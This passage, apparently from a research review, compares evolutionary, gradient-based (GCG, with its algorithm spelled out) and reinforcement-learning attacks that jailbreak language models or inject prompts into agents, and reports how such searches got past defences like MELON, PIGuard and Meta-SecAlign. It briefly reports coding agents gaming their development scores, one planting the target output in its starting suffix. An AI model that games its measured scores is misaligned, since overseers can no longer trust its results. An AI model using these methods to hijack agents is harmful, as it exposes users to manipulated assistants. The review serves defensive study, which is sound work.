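The differences are three and five cases out of 144, so they could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also uneven, because the random edits used a score that included whether the user's task was completed and a pairwise preference, while the archive search used a critic that could not see the agent's response. Still, if the archive made a large difference, it should have beaten plain sampling here. One possible reason it did not is that the mutator, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, was too weak to learn from the elites in its prompt.

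Samvelyan and colleagues found more benefit in giving the mutator past candidates from other cells, at least when the aim is to fill every cell. They compared their system with one version that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that rewrote prompts only within their own cell. Both versions filled the grid with fewer successful prompts against Llama 2-chat 7B. In a harmless variant, the system searched for trivia questions that a small model would answer wrongly. The questions' scores averaged 0.91 out of 1 with the archive and 0.79 when the mutator wrote each question from scratch.

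In another test, they searched for jailbreaks for the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and compared the results with those of PAIR, whose parallel attempts share no information. Both methods used the same mutator, and PAIR produced twice as many prompts. One safety classifier counted working prompts for 41 requests with the archive and 11 with PAIR. The benchmark's classifier counted seven and one. The archive search also had handwritten examples of each persuasion style, so the archive alone does not explain the gap.

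The two speciation experiments test a related idea, with harmful output from Llama 3.1 8B as the target. In the first, Shelar and Desell compared their system with and without species, running each version five times for 50 generations from 100 starting questions. The highest toxicity score was 0.73 with species and 0.47 without. The median score of the ten best prompts was 0.66 with species and 0.45 without, but the 95th percentile of all prompts was nearly the same, at 0.30 and 0.31. Species thus helped the search find a few extreme cases but didn't improve typical ones. The two versions may have used different numbers of queries despite running for the same number of generations, and Shelar and Desell didn't compare either with MAP-Elites.

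The follow-up is better controlled, with exactly 2,000 tested prompts per run, ten runs per version and the same starting population. Shelar and Desell took the average score of the 50 best prompts in each run, this time from a moderation system that rates illicit content, and report the median over runs:

| Grouping | Similarity measure | Median score of the best 50 | Median number of species |
|---|---|---|---|
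| Density | Embeddings | 0.80 | 55 |
| Density | Mutual implication | 0.80 | 2 |
| Leader | Embeddings | 0.69 | 89 |
| Leader | Mutual implication | 0.63 | 60.5 |
| None | None | 0.60 | None |

All four versions with species scored higher than the one without, but scores varied widely between runs of the same version. The 95% intervals for the advantage of density over leaders were −0.11 to 0.22 with embeddings and −0.004 to 0.32 with mutual implication, so both include zero. This variation also makes the smaller gaps between the versions with species and the one without uncertain.

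The version with two species tied for the highest score even though its largest species typically held 99.5% of the grouped prompts, so a good result here does not require many separate niches. How the versions retain old candidates and choose parents may matter as much as the grouping, since these also differed between the two grouping rules. Species did not prevent repetition either, as the best 50 prompts became more alike over time in every version.

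Qiao and colleagues attribute their high success rates to reusing and recombining archived plans, but they did not test their system without the archive.

### Finding one success or mapping many weaknesses

The evidence looks less contradictory when sorted by the purpose of the search. An attacker with one goal and one target needs only one working trigger, and often finds it before islands and grids can make a difference. For this attacker, a good mutator with a short list of past attempts is probably almost as effective as an elaborate database, except on hard cases where the first ideas fail.

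A developer who wants to know how a system can fail needs many different triggers, so the whole archive is the result. The two versions that tied at 0.80 produced archives that differed in variety. In the top score range, the version with embeddings had 21 species covering 20 topics. The version with mutual implication had 70 ungrouped prompts on only seven topics, and 34 of those prompts derived from the same starting question. An attacker might not care which archive they had, but a developer would learn much more from the one built with embeddings.

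The success rates of the two kinds of search therefore measure different things. The rate of about 92% that Samvelyan and colleagues report against Llama 2-chat 7B is the share of the 100 prompts in the final grid that worked, not the share of separate test cases that the search broke.

Averages can also hide the differences between categories, which are the most useful part of a map. Qiao and colleagues reached an overall rate of 35.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the rate was 91% for cybercrime and 0% for chemical and biological harms. For GPT-5.4, the corresponding rates were 88% and 47%. A zero is weaker evidence than a high rate because it may reflect either a robust safeguard, as they believe it does for Claude, or a search that ended too early.

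Developers can also use the archive as training data. Samvelyan and colleagues ran their search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B and trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the resulting archives. The success rate of the prompts in the other three archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. A new search against the retrained model still filled 39% of the grid with successful prompts.

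## Results against twelve published defences

The strongest evidence of what evolutionary search can do comes from Nasr and colleagues' tests of twelve published defences. Their attacks got past all twelve, most with an attack success rate above 90%, although most of the defences had originally reported rates near zero.

The study used evolutionary search against eight of the twelve defences, always with indirect prompt injection. It used reinforcement learning against the other four (StruQ, Data Sentinel and two jailbreak defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers), and also tried a gradient attack on one of them. The study therefore has no results for evolutionary search on jailbreaks.

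### Design of the tests

The search attacked each defence on the same 80 AgentDojo cases, with one run per case and at most 800 queries. The agent used one of four base models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B or Meta-SecAlign 70B. Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, so it is both a base model and one of the eight defences. The other seven defences are external and work with any of the four models. Testing each model with each external defence, and with none, gives 32 combinations.

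For comparison, the researchers also ran a static attack, AgentDojo's standard template, which presents the injection as an important instruction.

*AutoDojo* describes the study as a stress test by an attacker with white-box access and full knowledge of the defence, often with a human in the loop. That description does not fit the evolutionary search, which had no access to weights or gradients and ran without human guidance.

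### The eight defences

Two of the defences, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can recognise it as data. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes one version that puts symbols before and after the text, and another that inserts a special token throughout it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. *PISmith* (2026), a paper on a reinforcement-learning attack, explains that this is meant to keep the model on the user's task.

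*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) changes the model itself. It inserts an unrelated instruction into the data accompanying ordinary requests, usually at the beginning or the end. It then trains the model to prefer the answer it would have given without the insertion over an answer to the inserted instruction.

Four of the defences are detectors, which check outside text before the agent acts on it. Model Armor is a proprietary Google service. The other three are small classifiers: one from Protect AI, PromptGuard from Meta, and PIGuard. Meta trained PromptGuard on a large corpus of attacks, according to its *Model Cards & Prompt formats*.

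Li and Liu (2024) developed PIGuard, originally called InjecGuard, to reduce false alarms. In *InjecGuard*, they found that existing detectors often flagged harmless sentences containing words such as "ignore". After training their own classifier, they fed it each token in its vocabulary separately to see which ones it mistook for attacks. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences using those tokens and added these sentences to the training data.

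The eighth defence, *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. It stores every tool call from the second run and compares each new call in the original run with the whole list, because the agent may reach the injected task at different times in the two runs.

### Results with Gemini 2.5 Pro

| Defence | Static ASR | Search ASR | Median queries | Utility |
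|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Utility covers all of AgentDojo's user tasks, and the median includes only searches that found a working trigger. The figures for Protect AI leave out some injection tasks that the attacker could not complete because the detector wrongly flagged the secret to be stolen as an attack and removed it.

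The static attack did almost as well against Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor as against the undefended agent, so it was enough to show that these defences did little on this model. Prompt-based defences had also looked weak in tests by Zhu and colleagues. AgentDojo's strongest template succeeded in 51% of cases against an undefended GPT-4o agent, 44% when delimiters marked the outside text and 29% when the prompt repeated the user's request.

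Static testing was misleading for MELON and PIGuard. Both stopped the template every time, but the search got past MELON in 89% of cases and PIGuard in 71%.

With 80 cases, an attack success rate of 90% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the differences between PromptGuard, Model Armor, Protect AI and MELON are too small to rank them. The true margin is probably larger because many cases share an injection task, and a goal that is hard to achieve with one user task is often hard with another.

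### How much depends on the base model

The table below gives the search ASR for the other three models, with the median number of queries in brackets.

| Defence | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (14) | 96% (37) | 75% (58) |
| Spotlighting | 99% (14) | 99% (37) | 47% (73.5) |
| Prompt sandwiching | 100% (17) | 99% (37) | 69% (38) |
| PromptGuard | 99% (22) | 95% (53.5) | 75% (45) |
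| Model Armor | 82% (22) | 82% (70) | 56% (76) |
| Protect AI | 94% (22) | 94% (61) | 81% (81) |
| MELON | 95% (13) | 84% (77) | 71% (110) |
| PIGuard | 61% (45) | 64% (93) | 49% (82) |

Across the seven external defences, the search ASR averaged about 90% with Gemini and Llama, 88% with Meta-SecAlign and 64% with GPT-5 Mini. A summary could report, for example, that Model Armor fails 90% or 56% of the time, depending on the model used with it. Of the 32 combinations, 22 had an ASR above 80%. The ten exceptions were the four with PIGuard and six others with GPT-5 Mini.

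The GPT-5 Mini results also show how little a static test can reveal about a defence. The template never succeeded against this model, with or without a defence. A developer who used it to test PromptGuard would have measured an ASR of 0% and might have credited PromptGuard, but the search ASR was 75% both with and without PromptGuard.

The lowest figure in the study is 47%, for GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences do not make agents more robust. That holds for the other three models, but against GPT-5 Mini the search broke about 22 fewer of the 80 cases with Spotlighting than without a defence. A difference this large is unlikely to come from chance, but it is the most extreme of many comparisons, and such results tend to shrink when researchers repeat the experiment. The competition with human attackers, described below, found no similar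 effect. In its one scenario with Spotlighting, the share of successful submissions against GPT-5 Mini fell from 0.5% to 0.4% at low reasoning effort and rose from 0.2% to 0.9% at medium effort.

Comparing Llama with Meta-SecAlign isolates the effect of training against injections, since Meta-SecAlign is a fine-tuned version of Llama. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, who developed Meta-SecAlign, measured an attack success rate of 1.9% for AgentDojo's static attack. The evolutionary search succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 96% of cases, compared with 100% against ordinary Llama. But successful searches against it took longer in all eight settings, with medians two to six times those for Llama.

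This delay could matter to an attacker who has to test every calendar note on somebody else's assistant, because 37 strange invitations would attract attention. The 23 extra queries matter little to an attacker with a private copy of the agent. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues now acknowledge that their model remains vulnerable to search-based attacks, and cite this study.

### PIGuard and the cost of blocking

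PIGuard held up best overall, with a search ASR between 49% and 71%, but agents using it completed far fewer of their users' tasks. Utility fell from 74% to 39% with Gemini and from 72% to 54% with GPT-5 Mini. A detector that deletes much of what the agent reads will also delete many triggers, even if it can't recognise them. For example, removing half of all calendar descriptions at random would block about half of the marmalade notes.

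Indiscriminate blocking cannot fully explain PIGuard's lower ASR, however, because Protect AI's detector blocked at least as much. With all four models, agents completed no more tasks with Protect AI than with PIGuard, yet the search did better against Protect AI, with an ASR between 81% and 94%. Leaving out impossible injection tasks raises these rates somewhat. PIGuard seems to be better at telling attacks from ordinary text.

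It is unknown whether that advantage would hold at an acceptable false-alarm rate. Nasr and colleagues point out that a usable detector would need a higher threshold for flagging text, which would let more triggers through. They also found that many successful triggers were not obviously harmful and did not openly try to override the user. Where organisers often ask people to confirm attendance or follow a booking procedure, a detector that sees only an invitation's text has little basis for telling fake requests from real ones.

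The losses are surprising given PIGuard's purpose. Li and Liu tested it on 339 harmless sentences full of suspicious words, and it did much better than other open detectors. But those sentences were short and self-contained, whereas an agent reads emails, web pages and files. One false alarm can remove the information the agent needs for a task.

*AutoDojo* later attacked some of the same defences with its much shorter search, in which a single injection had to work across different user requests. With GPT-4o mini, its ASR was 28.0% against PIGuard and 15.4% against Protect AI's detector. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, its ASR against PIGuard was 4.6%. The two studies used different models and cases, so the gap between their results does not show how much a larger budget or better feedback helps. The order of the two detectors also reversed between the studies, which is a reason not to treat either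 study as a general ranking of defences.

### MELON and knowledge of the defence

MELON's original results were among the best of the eight. Zhu and colleagues reported that four static attacks had an average ASR against it of 0.24% with GPT-4o and 1.27% with Llama 3.3 70B. MELON also provides the clearest test of whether a search can remain defence-agnostic.

With Llama as the base model, the search broke all 80 cases when there was no defence. With MELON in place, it broke 76% of them when the mutator had no description of the defence and 95% when it had one, so MELON protected about 19 cases from the uninformed search but only about four from the informed one. The informed mutator could look from the start for triggers that act differently in MELON's two runs, while the uninformed mutator found them only by chance.

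The experiment covers only one defence and one base model, so the 19-point gain may not hold for others. When *AutoDojo* gave its mutator PIGuard's scores, the extra information had the opposite effect. This may be because a description of how MELON works suggests a strategy, whereas a detector's score only rates the latest attempt.

In the full table of results, the 95% for Llama with MELON comes from the informed attack. The figures of 89%, 84% and 71% for the other three models could also come from informed attacks, and a sample trigger against Gemini gives the agent different instructions for different tasks. If these figures do come from informed attacks, they overstate what a strictly defence-agnostic search can do against MELON.

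The static results also differ. Nasr and colleagues measured a static ASR of 23% for MELON with Llama, while Zhu and colleagues found no more than 2.86% for any of their four static attacks on that model. The choice of cases or implementation details may explain this, but part of the difference between the published figure and the search result was present before any search began.

Zhu and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee for an extended version of MELON. It runs the agent with *n* different substitute requests, measures how closely the tool calls in each run match the original ones, and raises an alarm if the average similarity exceeds a threshold θ. If attacks produce an expected similarity of μ, and μ is above θ, the probability of missing an attack is at most

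exp(−2*n*(μ − θ)²).

With *n* = 100, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.03%. But an attacker can lower μ by making the substitute runs differ from the original, and the bound no longer applies once μ falls below θ. More runs then make the average more likely to fall below θ, so the attack is even less likely to raise an alarm. The guarantee may therefore not hold for adaptive attacks, which try to behave differently from what the designers expected.

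### Why the search levels off

On easy targets, the search levelled off after 100 to 200 queries because it had already broken every case. On GPT-5 Mini, many cases remained unbroken, and the pattern of successes gives some information about them.

For GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, 53% of cases were still unbroken after 800 queries. If every query had the same chance of success in every case, only 0.05% would be. Half of the cases would be broken within the median number of queries, *m*, and half of the remainder within the next *m*, so the share still unbroken after *n* queries would be 2^(−*n*/*m*), where *m* is 73.5 for this model and defence.

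Either some cases are much harder than others, or a search that has not succeeded early becomes less likely to succeed later. The first would happen if GPT-5 Mini reliably refuses certain actions whatever the trigger, and the second if the database fills with variations on an approach that cannot work. More queries in the same run would help little in either situation, but starting a new run could help in the second.

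The median also covers only the successful searches. For GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, the search failed in more than half of the 80 cases, so a median over all of them would exceed 800 queries. An attacker therefore can't use the reported median of 73.5 to estimate how many queries a new case will take.

### Comparison with human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also organised a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which people wrote injections for AgentDojo scenarios. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Twenty-nine combinations of scenario, model and defence appeared in both the competition and the search experiments.

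| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary search, one run each | 69% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| All participants together | 100% |

The search broke 20 of the 29 scenarios and the best human participant broke about 22, a difference too small to show that either is the better attacker. Two other people tried all 29, and both did worse than the search. The automated attack, which needs no expert for each target, therefore performed about as well as a skilled and motivated person.

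In the 100% figure, a scenario counts as broken if any participant succeeded, and up to about 500 people attempted each one. If each of 300 participants had a 1% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed 95% of the time. But the search got a single run. Even so, the participants found working injections in all nine scenarios where the search had failed, so all nine could be broken.

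People also spent more time on some scenarios than on others, while the search followed the same procedure with the same limit in every scenario. Nasr and colleagues say that a fixed number of attempts per person would have made the comparison more reliable. Participants competing for prizes earned more points for shorter injections, so someone who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions that might fail. Such failures lower the share of successful submissions.

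That share is still useful for comparing the same scenario with and without a defence. The researchers report it for five defences with six model configurations each, or 30 pairs. In 17 pairs, submissions succeeded more often when the defence was active. With PromptGuard, for example, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A detector seems unlikely to make an agent easier to attack, so the increase probably reflects who took part, or participants reusing injections that had worked elsewhere. The rate fell in only ten pairs, five of which used MELON. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode, MELON reduced it from 11.1% to 0.4%. The share of successful attempts can thus fall sharply even when a persistent group still succeeds.

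### Restarts and repeated trials

It would be fairer to compare a crowd with several independent searches. If one run has a 69% chance of breaking a given scenario, the chance that at least one of two runs breaks it is 1 − 0.31², or about 90%. With three runs, the chance rises to 97%.

These figures are upper limits, because they assume that all scenarios are equally difficult. Let *p* be the chance that one run breaks a particular scenario, and μ the average of *p* over all scenarios. The expected share broken after two runs is

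1 − (1 − μ)² − Var(*p*),

where Var(*p*), the variance, measures how much the chances differ between scenarios. Suppose half of the scenarios always fall and the other half fall 38% of the time. The average is still 69%, but the variance is 0.096, so two runs break only 81%. In the extreme case, 69% of scenarios always fall and 31% never do, and restarts achieve nothing.

The real value is between 69% and 90%. The high variance between runs suggests that many scenarios have an intermediate chance of success on any one run, so restarts should help. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to produce a high ASR against GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this. Most progress comes within the first 200 queries, so four searches of 200 queries might do better than one of 800.

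Repetition also matters because the search counts a case as broken as soon as one trigger works once. A trigger that works 30% of the time has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in eight trials. One success is enough to show a developer that an agent can be hijacked. An attacker who can send eight invitations has that 94% chance, but one who can send only a single invitation has a 30% chance.

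The first trigger to succeed may be less reliable than that. If a search tries 50 notes in random order, and 40 of them work 1% of the time while ten work 10% of the time, the weak notes produce 0.4 successes on average and the better ones produce 1.0. A success therefore comes from a weak note more than a quarter of the time, and the winning note would work again in only about 7% of later attempts. A search ASR of 90% means the search found a trigger in 90% of cases, not that the assistant has a 90% chance of obeying the next invitation it reads.

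## Comparison with gradient-based attacks

The search that got past these defences used no gradients, although an attacker could have computed them for Llama 3.3 70B and Meta-SecAlign, whose parameters are public. Nasr and colleagues tried a gradient attack only on RPO, a jailbreak defence that adds an optimised passage to the prompt. The attack reached an ASR of 96% on HarmBench, close to the 98% of their reinforcement-learning attack. They never ran a gradient attack and their evolutionary search on the same target. Other studies allow a rough comparison, and the result depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to output.

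### How GCG works

The attack on RPO was GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG leaves the user's request unchanged, adds a 20-token suffix, and improves the suffix one token at a time.

GCG needs a target text *y* for the model to produce. For jailbreaks, Zou and colleagues chose an opening that agrees to the request and restates it, expecting the model to then comply. A complete harmful answer would be a poor target because many other answers would serve the attacker equally well, and the model may assign a very low probability to the chosen one. A single agreeable word would be too short, since a suffix could make that word likely by changing the subject to something harmless.

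The token-forcing loss measures how far the model is from producing the target:

*L*(*t*) = −Σ log P(*y*ⱼ | C(*x*, *t*), *y*₁, …, *y*ⱼ₋₁),

where *t* is the suffix and the sum runs over the tokens of *y*. In the "marmalade" example used earlier for perplexity, the loss is 7.8 at first and 5.5 once the first token becomes ten times as likely.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20 positions, there are two million ways to change one token of the suffix. GCG uses the gradient to decide which of them to try, and repeats these steps:

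1. It represents the token at each position *i* as a list with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient *g*ᵢ of the loss with respect to each list. Replacing token *a* with token *b* should then change the loss by roughly *g*ᵢ[*b*] − *g*ᵢ[*a*].
2. At each position, it shortlists the 256 tokens with the most promising estimates, which makes 5,120 possible substitutions in all.
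3. It draws 512 substitutions at random from the shortlist and computes the actual loss for each.
4. It adopts the substitution with the lowest loss, even if that loss is higher than before.

The gradient's estimate of the loss can be wrong. It may predict a fall from 7.8 to 6.9 for a substitution that raises the loss to 8.3. GCG uses the gradient to exclude more than 99% of the possible substitutions, then chooses from the rest by measured loss.

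Attacks that use the same gradients can also perform very differently depending on which candidates they test. AutoPrompt, an earlier attack, uses the same gradients as GCG but picks one position in advance and tests substitutions only there. With the same number of evaluations, GCG made Vicuna 7B produce an exact target text in 88% of cases, while AutoPrompt did so in 25%. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the rates were 57% and 3%.

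### The cost of 256,000 evaluations

Almost all of the compute in GCG's original setup goes to its 256,000 evaluations (500 steps of 512). The 500 gradients add less than 1%, since a forward and backward pass together are commonly estimated to take three times the compute of a forward pass alone.

The evolutionary search uses 800 queries, 320 times fewer than GCG's 256,000 evaluations, but each query is a full agent run. If a GCG evaluation covers 100 tokens and an agent run needs five model calls of 5,000 tokens each, the totals are similar, at 25.6 million tokens for GCG and 20 million for the evolutionary search. This leaves out the mutator and the critic, which can be larger models than the target.

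If GCG attacked an agent with 5,000 tokens of context per evaluation, the original 256,000 evaluations would cover 1.28 billion tokens for each trigger. An attacker can avoid some of this computation by storing the model's calculations for the text before the trigger, but the full procedure still requires a lot of computation.

### Where gradients lose their advantage

Several problems make gradients less useful against agents.

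A suffix found by GCG has to survive conversion to text. GCG chooses tokens, but an attacker can only place text in a calendar invitation, and the agent's software then divides that text into tokens again. Two tokens that GCG placed side by side may merge into a different one, so the agent receives a sequence that GCG never tested. Hofer and colleagues therefore converted every candidate to text and back and rejected any that changed. They also allowed only ordinary printable characters, because others might not survive the data formats that agents use. A mutator that writes text avoids the mismatch between tested and received tokens.

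The attacker also needs the target's parameters. For a closed model, they have to optimise the suffix on open models and hope it transfers. In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised several suffixes on open models and tried them on 388 harmful requests. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. Longer optimisation sometimes made transfer worse, because the suffix became too specific to the models used to find it. Transfer to a recent agent was much weaker in Hofer (2025), *Automated Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Agents*, the master's thesis behind the later paper by Hofer and colleagues. Triggers optimised on small open models succeeded against GPT-5 less than 2% of the time, while TAP, which could query GPT-5 directly, reached about 5%.

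GCG's triggers are also easy to spot. The loss doesn't reward readable text, so the optimised tokens tend to be unrelated fragments of words, code and punctuation, which a perplexity filter can detect. In the version for agents, these fragments surround a plain statement of the attacker's goal, which GCG never rewrites, so a detector that looks for commands can still find it. An evolutionary search can rephrase the command as a company policy or a booking procedure, and many of the triggers that got past detectors were phrased this way.

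Tool use also limits gradient-based attacks, because a gradient can pass only through continuous calculations. When an agent looks up a calendar, its output becomes text, ordinary software carries out the request, and the result returns as new input, so the gradient stops at the lookup. GCG can optimise one response with everything before it held fixed, but it can't calculate how a trigger would affect the agent three tool calls later. A separate detector often has a different vocabulary from the agent's model, so its gradients refer to different tokens and can't simply be added to the model's. Zou and colleagues could add up gradients from several models because those models shared a vocabulary.

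Finally, a low loss may not produce the tool call that the attacker wants. Hofer and colleagues found that the call itself, in the exact format the software expects, was a long and fragile target text. They instead had a language model turn each goal into a sentence in which the agent announces that it will carry out the goal, and this worked better in a small test. But GCG was then optimising for the announcement rather than the call, and Qwen3-4B often fails to follow through on such announcements. The critic in an evolutionary search is also an imperfect guide, but the search tests each candidate on the whole agent and stops only when the goal is met.

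### Tests on Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B

*Learning to Inject* compares GCG with evolutionary search on two small open models. It uses 80 AgentDojo cases, which combine five user tasks with four injection tasks in each of the four environments. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 11.2% (6–20) | 6.7% (3–14) | Not stated |
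| Instruction between random tokens | 9.7% (5–19) | 5.9% (3–14) | Not stated |
| GCG | 23.0% (15–33) | 20.2% (13–30) | Hofer's experiments |
| Random edits to the best suffix | 30.0% (21–41) | 26.3% (18–37) | New experiment |
| TAP | 36.6% (27–47) | Not reported | Hofer's experiments |
| Evolutionary search | 40.0% (30–51) | 35.0% (25–46) | New experiment, rebuilt attack |

*Learning to Inject* gives no intervals for evolutionary search. The intervals in the table come from applying the paper's formula to 32 and 28 successes in 80 cases.

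Evolutionary search is 17 percentage points ahead of GCG on Qwen and 15 ahead on Gemma. If the 80 cases were independent, the 95% intervals for these differences would be about 3 to 31 points and 1 to 28 points, both just excluding zero. But the cases share only 16 injection tasks, so the real uncertainty is larger. The gap between evolutionary search and TAP could easily be due to chance.

A bigger problem is that the figures come from different sources. *Learning to Inject* aimed for equivalent query budgets, but it took the GCG and TAP results from Hofer's experiments without rerunning the attacks. The published figures also differ, for unclear reasons. For Qwen, Hofer's thesis reports 25.2% for GCG and 45.2% for TAP, and the later paper by Hofer and colleagues reports 24.1% and 45.2%. The discrepancy hardly affects GCG, which stays between 23% and 25%, but the higher figure would put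 TAP ahead of evolutionary search.

The attacks may also have had different numbers of attempts on the agent. An evolutionary search tries up to 260 candidates on the agent and needs only one to work. GCG selects candidates by their loss, so it can discard a trigger that would have worked on the agent in favor of one with a slightly lower loss. The number of attempts matters in Hofer's own results, where TAP's success rate on Qwen reached 72.5% when one success in several attempts was enough. The starting points probably differed too. In *Learning to Inject*, the reinforcement-learning attack adds its suffix to a hand-written injection template, and the rebuilt evolutionary search seems to do the same, while GCG places its trigger around a bare statement of the goal.

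On the other hand, the rebuilt evolutionary search was handicapped by a small mutator and a critic that did not receive the agent's response, yet it still did better than an attack with full access to the model's parameters. This is reasonable evidence that gradients are not essential for attacking small agents.

The other rows suggest why. Placing random tokens around the instruction did no better than the instruction alone, while the tokens GCG chose roughly doubled the success rate on Qwen and tripled it on Gemma. Yet in the earlier test by Hofer and colleagues, GCG did about as well when it proposed substitutions at random as when it used the gradient. Most of GCG's benefit on agents therefore seems to come from testing many substitutions and keeping the best, which any search can do, even without the gradient.

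### Coding agents that improve gradient attacks

The strongest evidence for gradient attacks comes from *Claudini*, by Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026). They gave coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, a library of 33 published attacks and their results. Most of the attacks were based on gradients. An agent read the results, wrote a new attack algorithm, tested it on a GPU cluster, studied the outcome and started again, usually for about 100 rounds.

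The best algorithms succeeded in 50 of 50 cases against Meta-SecAlign 70B. The best published attack succeeded in 82%, even after a conventional program tuned its settings. The 95% intervals, about 93–100% and 69–90%, don't overlap. The best algorithms were developed without using this model or prompt injection.

The agents had developed their attacks on a more abstract task: finding a 15-token suffix that makes a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. A random sequence has no meaning to exploit, so a method that does well should be good at reducing the loss in general. Every attack had the same budget of 10^17 arithmetic operations per target. For a model with seven billion parameters, this allows roughly 290,000 evaluations of 25 tokens each, slightly more than GCG's original budget.

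Panfilov and colleagues then tested the algorithms on target sequences that the agents had never seen and on five models, two of which had played no part in development. The average loss across the five models was:

| Attack | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Best gradient-free attack | 10.51 |
| GCG, original settings | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned settings | 3.26 |
| Best published attack, tuned settings | 2.51 |
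| Best agent-designed attack | 1.85 |

The improvement was uneven. On Llama 2 7B, the two agent-designed attacks with the best averages did slightly worse than GCG with its original settings.

Testing on new targets was important because the agents sometimes improved their scores without improving the attack. In another experiment, Claude started each run from the best suffix of the previous one and searched for lucky random starting points. This sharply reduced the loss during development but didn't help on new targets. GPT-5.5 noticed that it could put the desired output into the starting suffix, which made the test easy but gave it no information about optimisation.

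Most of the progress came from combining and tuning published methods. Two agents independently arrived at an algorithm that starts each position of the suffix as a weighted mixture of all tokens, then adjusts the weights by gradient descent and gradually concentrates each mixture on a single token. This idea and a second one, which rescales the gradients inside the model, were both in the library. The agents did much better when they could build on the library's three years of human research than when they started with only GCG and internet access. Claude Opus 4.6's best loss during development was 0.12 with the whole library and 2.12 without it. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 1.06 and 6.03.

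### Why the 100% cannot be ranked against tool-call attacks

Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search broke 96% of its cases against the same 70-billion-parameter model, but its goal was different from that of Panfilov and colleagues' attack. Panfilov and colleagues made the model output one fixed word instead of an answer, and the token-forcing loss measures progress towards that goal almost perfectly. The evolutionary search had to make an agent call the right tool with the right arguments, possibly after several other steps, and the search had no access to the model's parameters or probabilities.

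In the fixed-word test, each optimised suffix also followed a plain command to output the word, and the model received the resulting tokens directly. The attack did not check whether a suffix would keep the same tokens after conversion to text and back, so some of the 50 might fail in a real document. Comparing the two attacks would require running both on the same AgentDojo cases, with triggers delivered as text.

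The result shows that GCG's poor performance on agents is not a limit of gradient attacks in general. Tuning alone lowered GCG's average loss by about a quarter, and Panfilov and colleagues urge researchers to compare new attacks with tuned versions of old ones. A better optimiser might do better on agents, although it would still optimise for the agent saying it will act rather than for the action itself.

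The results in the loss table are not enough to judge evolutionary search, because none of the four gradient-free attacks that Panfilov and colleagues tested uses a language model to rewrite triggers from feedback. The table's task, forcing random target tokens, is also where gradients have their greatest advantage. A mutator's knowledge of language helps little there, since no pretext or disguise makes a meaningless sequence more plausible. It is more useful for persuading an agent to create a calendar entry.

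### Searching for triggers and searching for algorithms

*Claudini* also involves two searches, one inside the other. The inner search looks for a trigger: given a model and a target text, an algorithm *M* returns a suffix *M*(*y*). The outer search looks for the algorithm that makes

average over targets *y* of *L*(*M*(*y*))

as small as possible. Evolutionary trigger search has only the inner level. It might find a note that gets "marmalade" into Thursday's summary, but a different goal generally requires a new search. An algorithm search produces a program that can look for a note for any goal.

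The outer search takes a lot of compute, but the attacker runs it only once. With 100 rounds, five targets per round and 10^17 operations per target, developing an algorithm takes about 5 × 10^19 operations, the equivalent of 500 separate attacks. After that, attacking each new target takes no more compute than it would with GCG and no longer requires the coding agent.

Algorithms can also transfer between models when triggers do not. Hofer's triggers from small models were nearly useless against GPT-5, while algorithms developed on models with seven billion parameters worked on an unrelated model ten times larger. This transfer is less demanding because the algorithm computes fresh gradients on the new model, which requires access to its parameters.

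The outer search in *Claudini* closely resembles AlphaEvolve's loop, but it searches over attack algorithms instead of mathematical programs. The 100% result is therefore evidence that gradients are useful for choosing tokens and that language models are useful for improving the procedure that chooses them.

A coding agent could also apply the outer search to evolutionary attacks, rewriting the mutator's instructions, the critic's scale or the rule for choosing parents, and testing each version on cases it had not seen. Nasr and colleagues did not tune the settings of their evolutionary search, so it may have as much room for improvement as GCG did. But each test would require many complete agent runs, so this outer search would be slower and more expensive than one that measures the loss on 25 tokens.

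## Comparison with reinforcement-learning attackers

An attacker who cannot compute gradients in the target can use reinforcement learning to train their own model to write triggers. The attacker rewards each trigger according to the target's behaviour, then uses gradients in their own model to update its weights so that it writes more triggers like the rewarded ones. The target stays a black box, as it does in evolutionary search.

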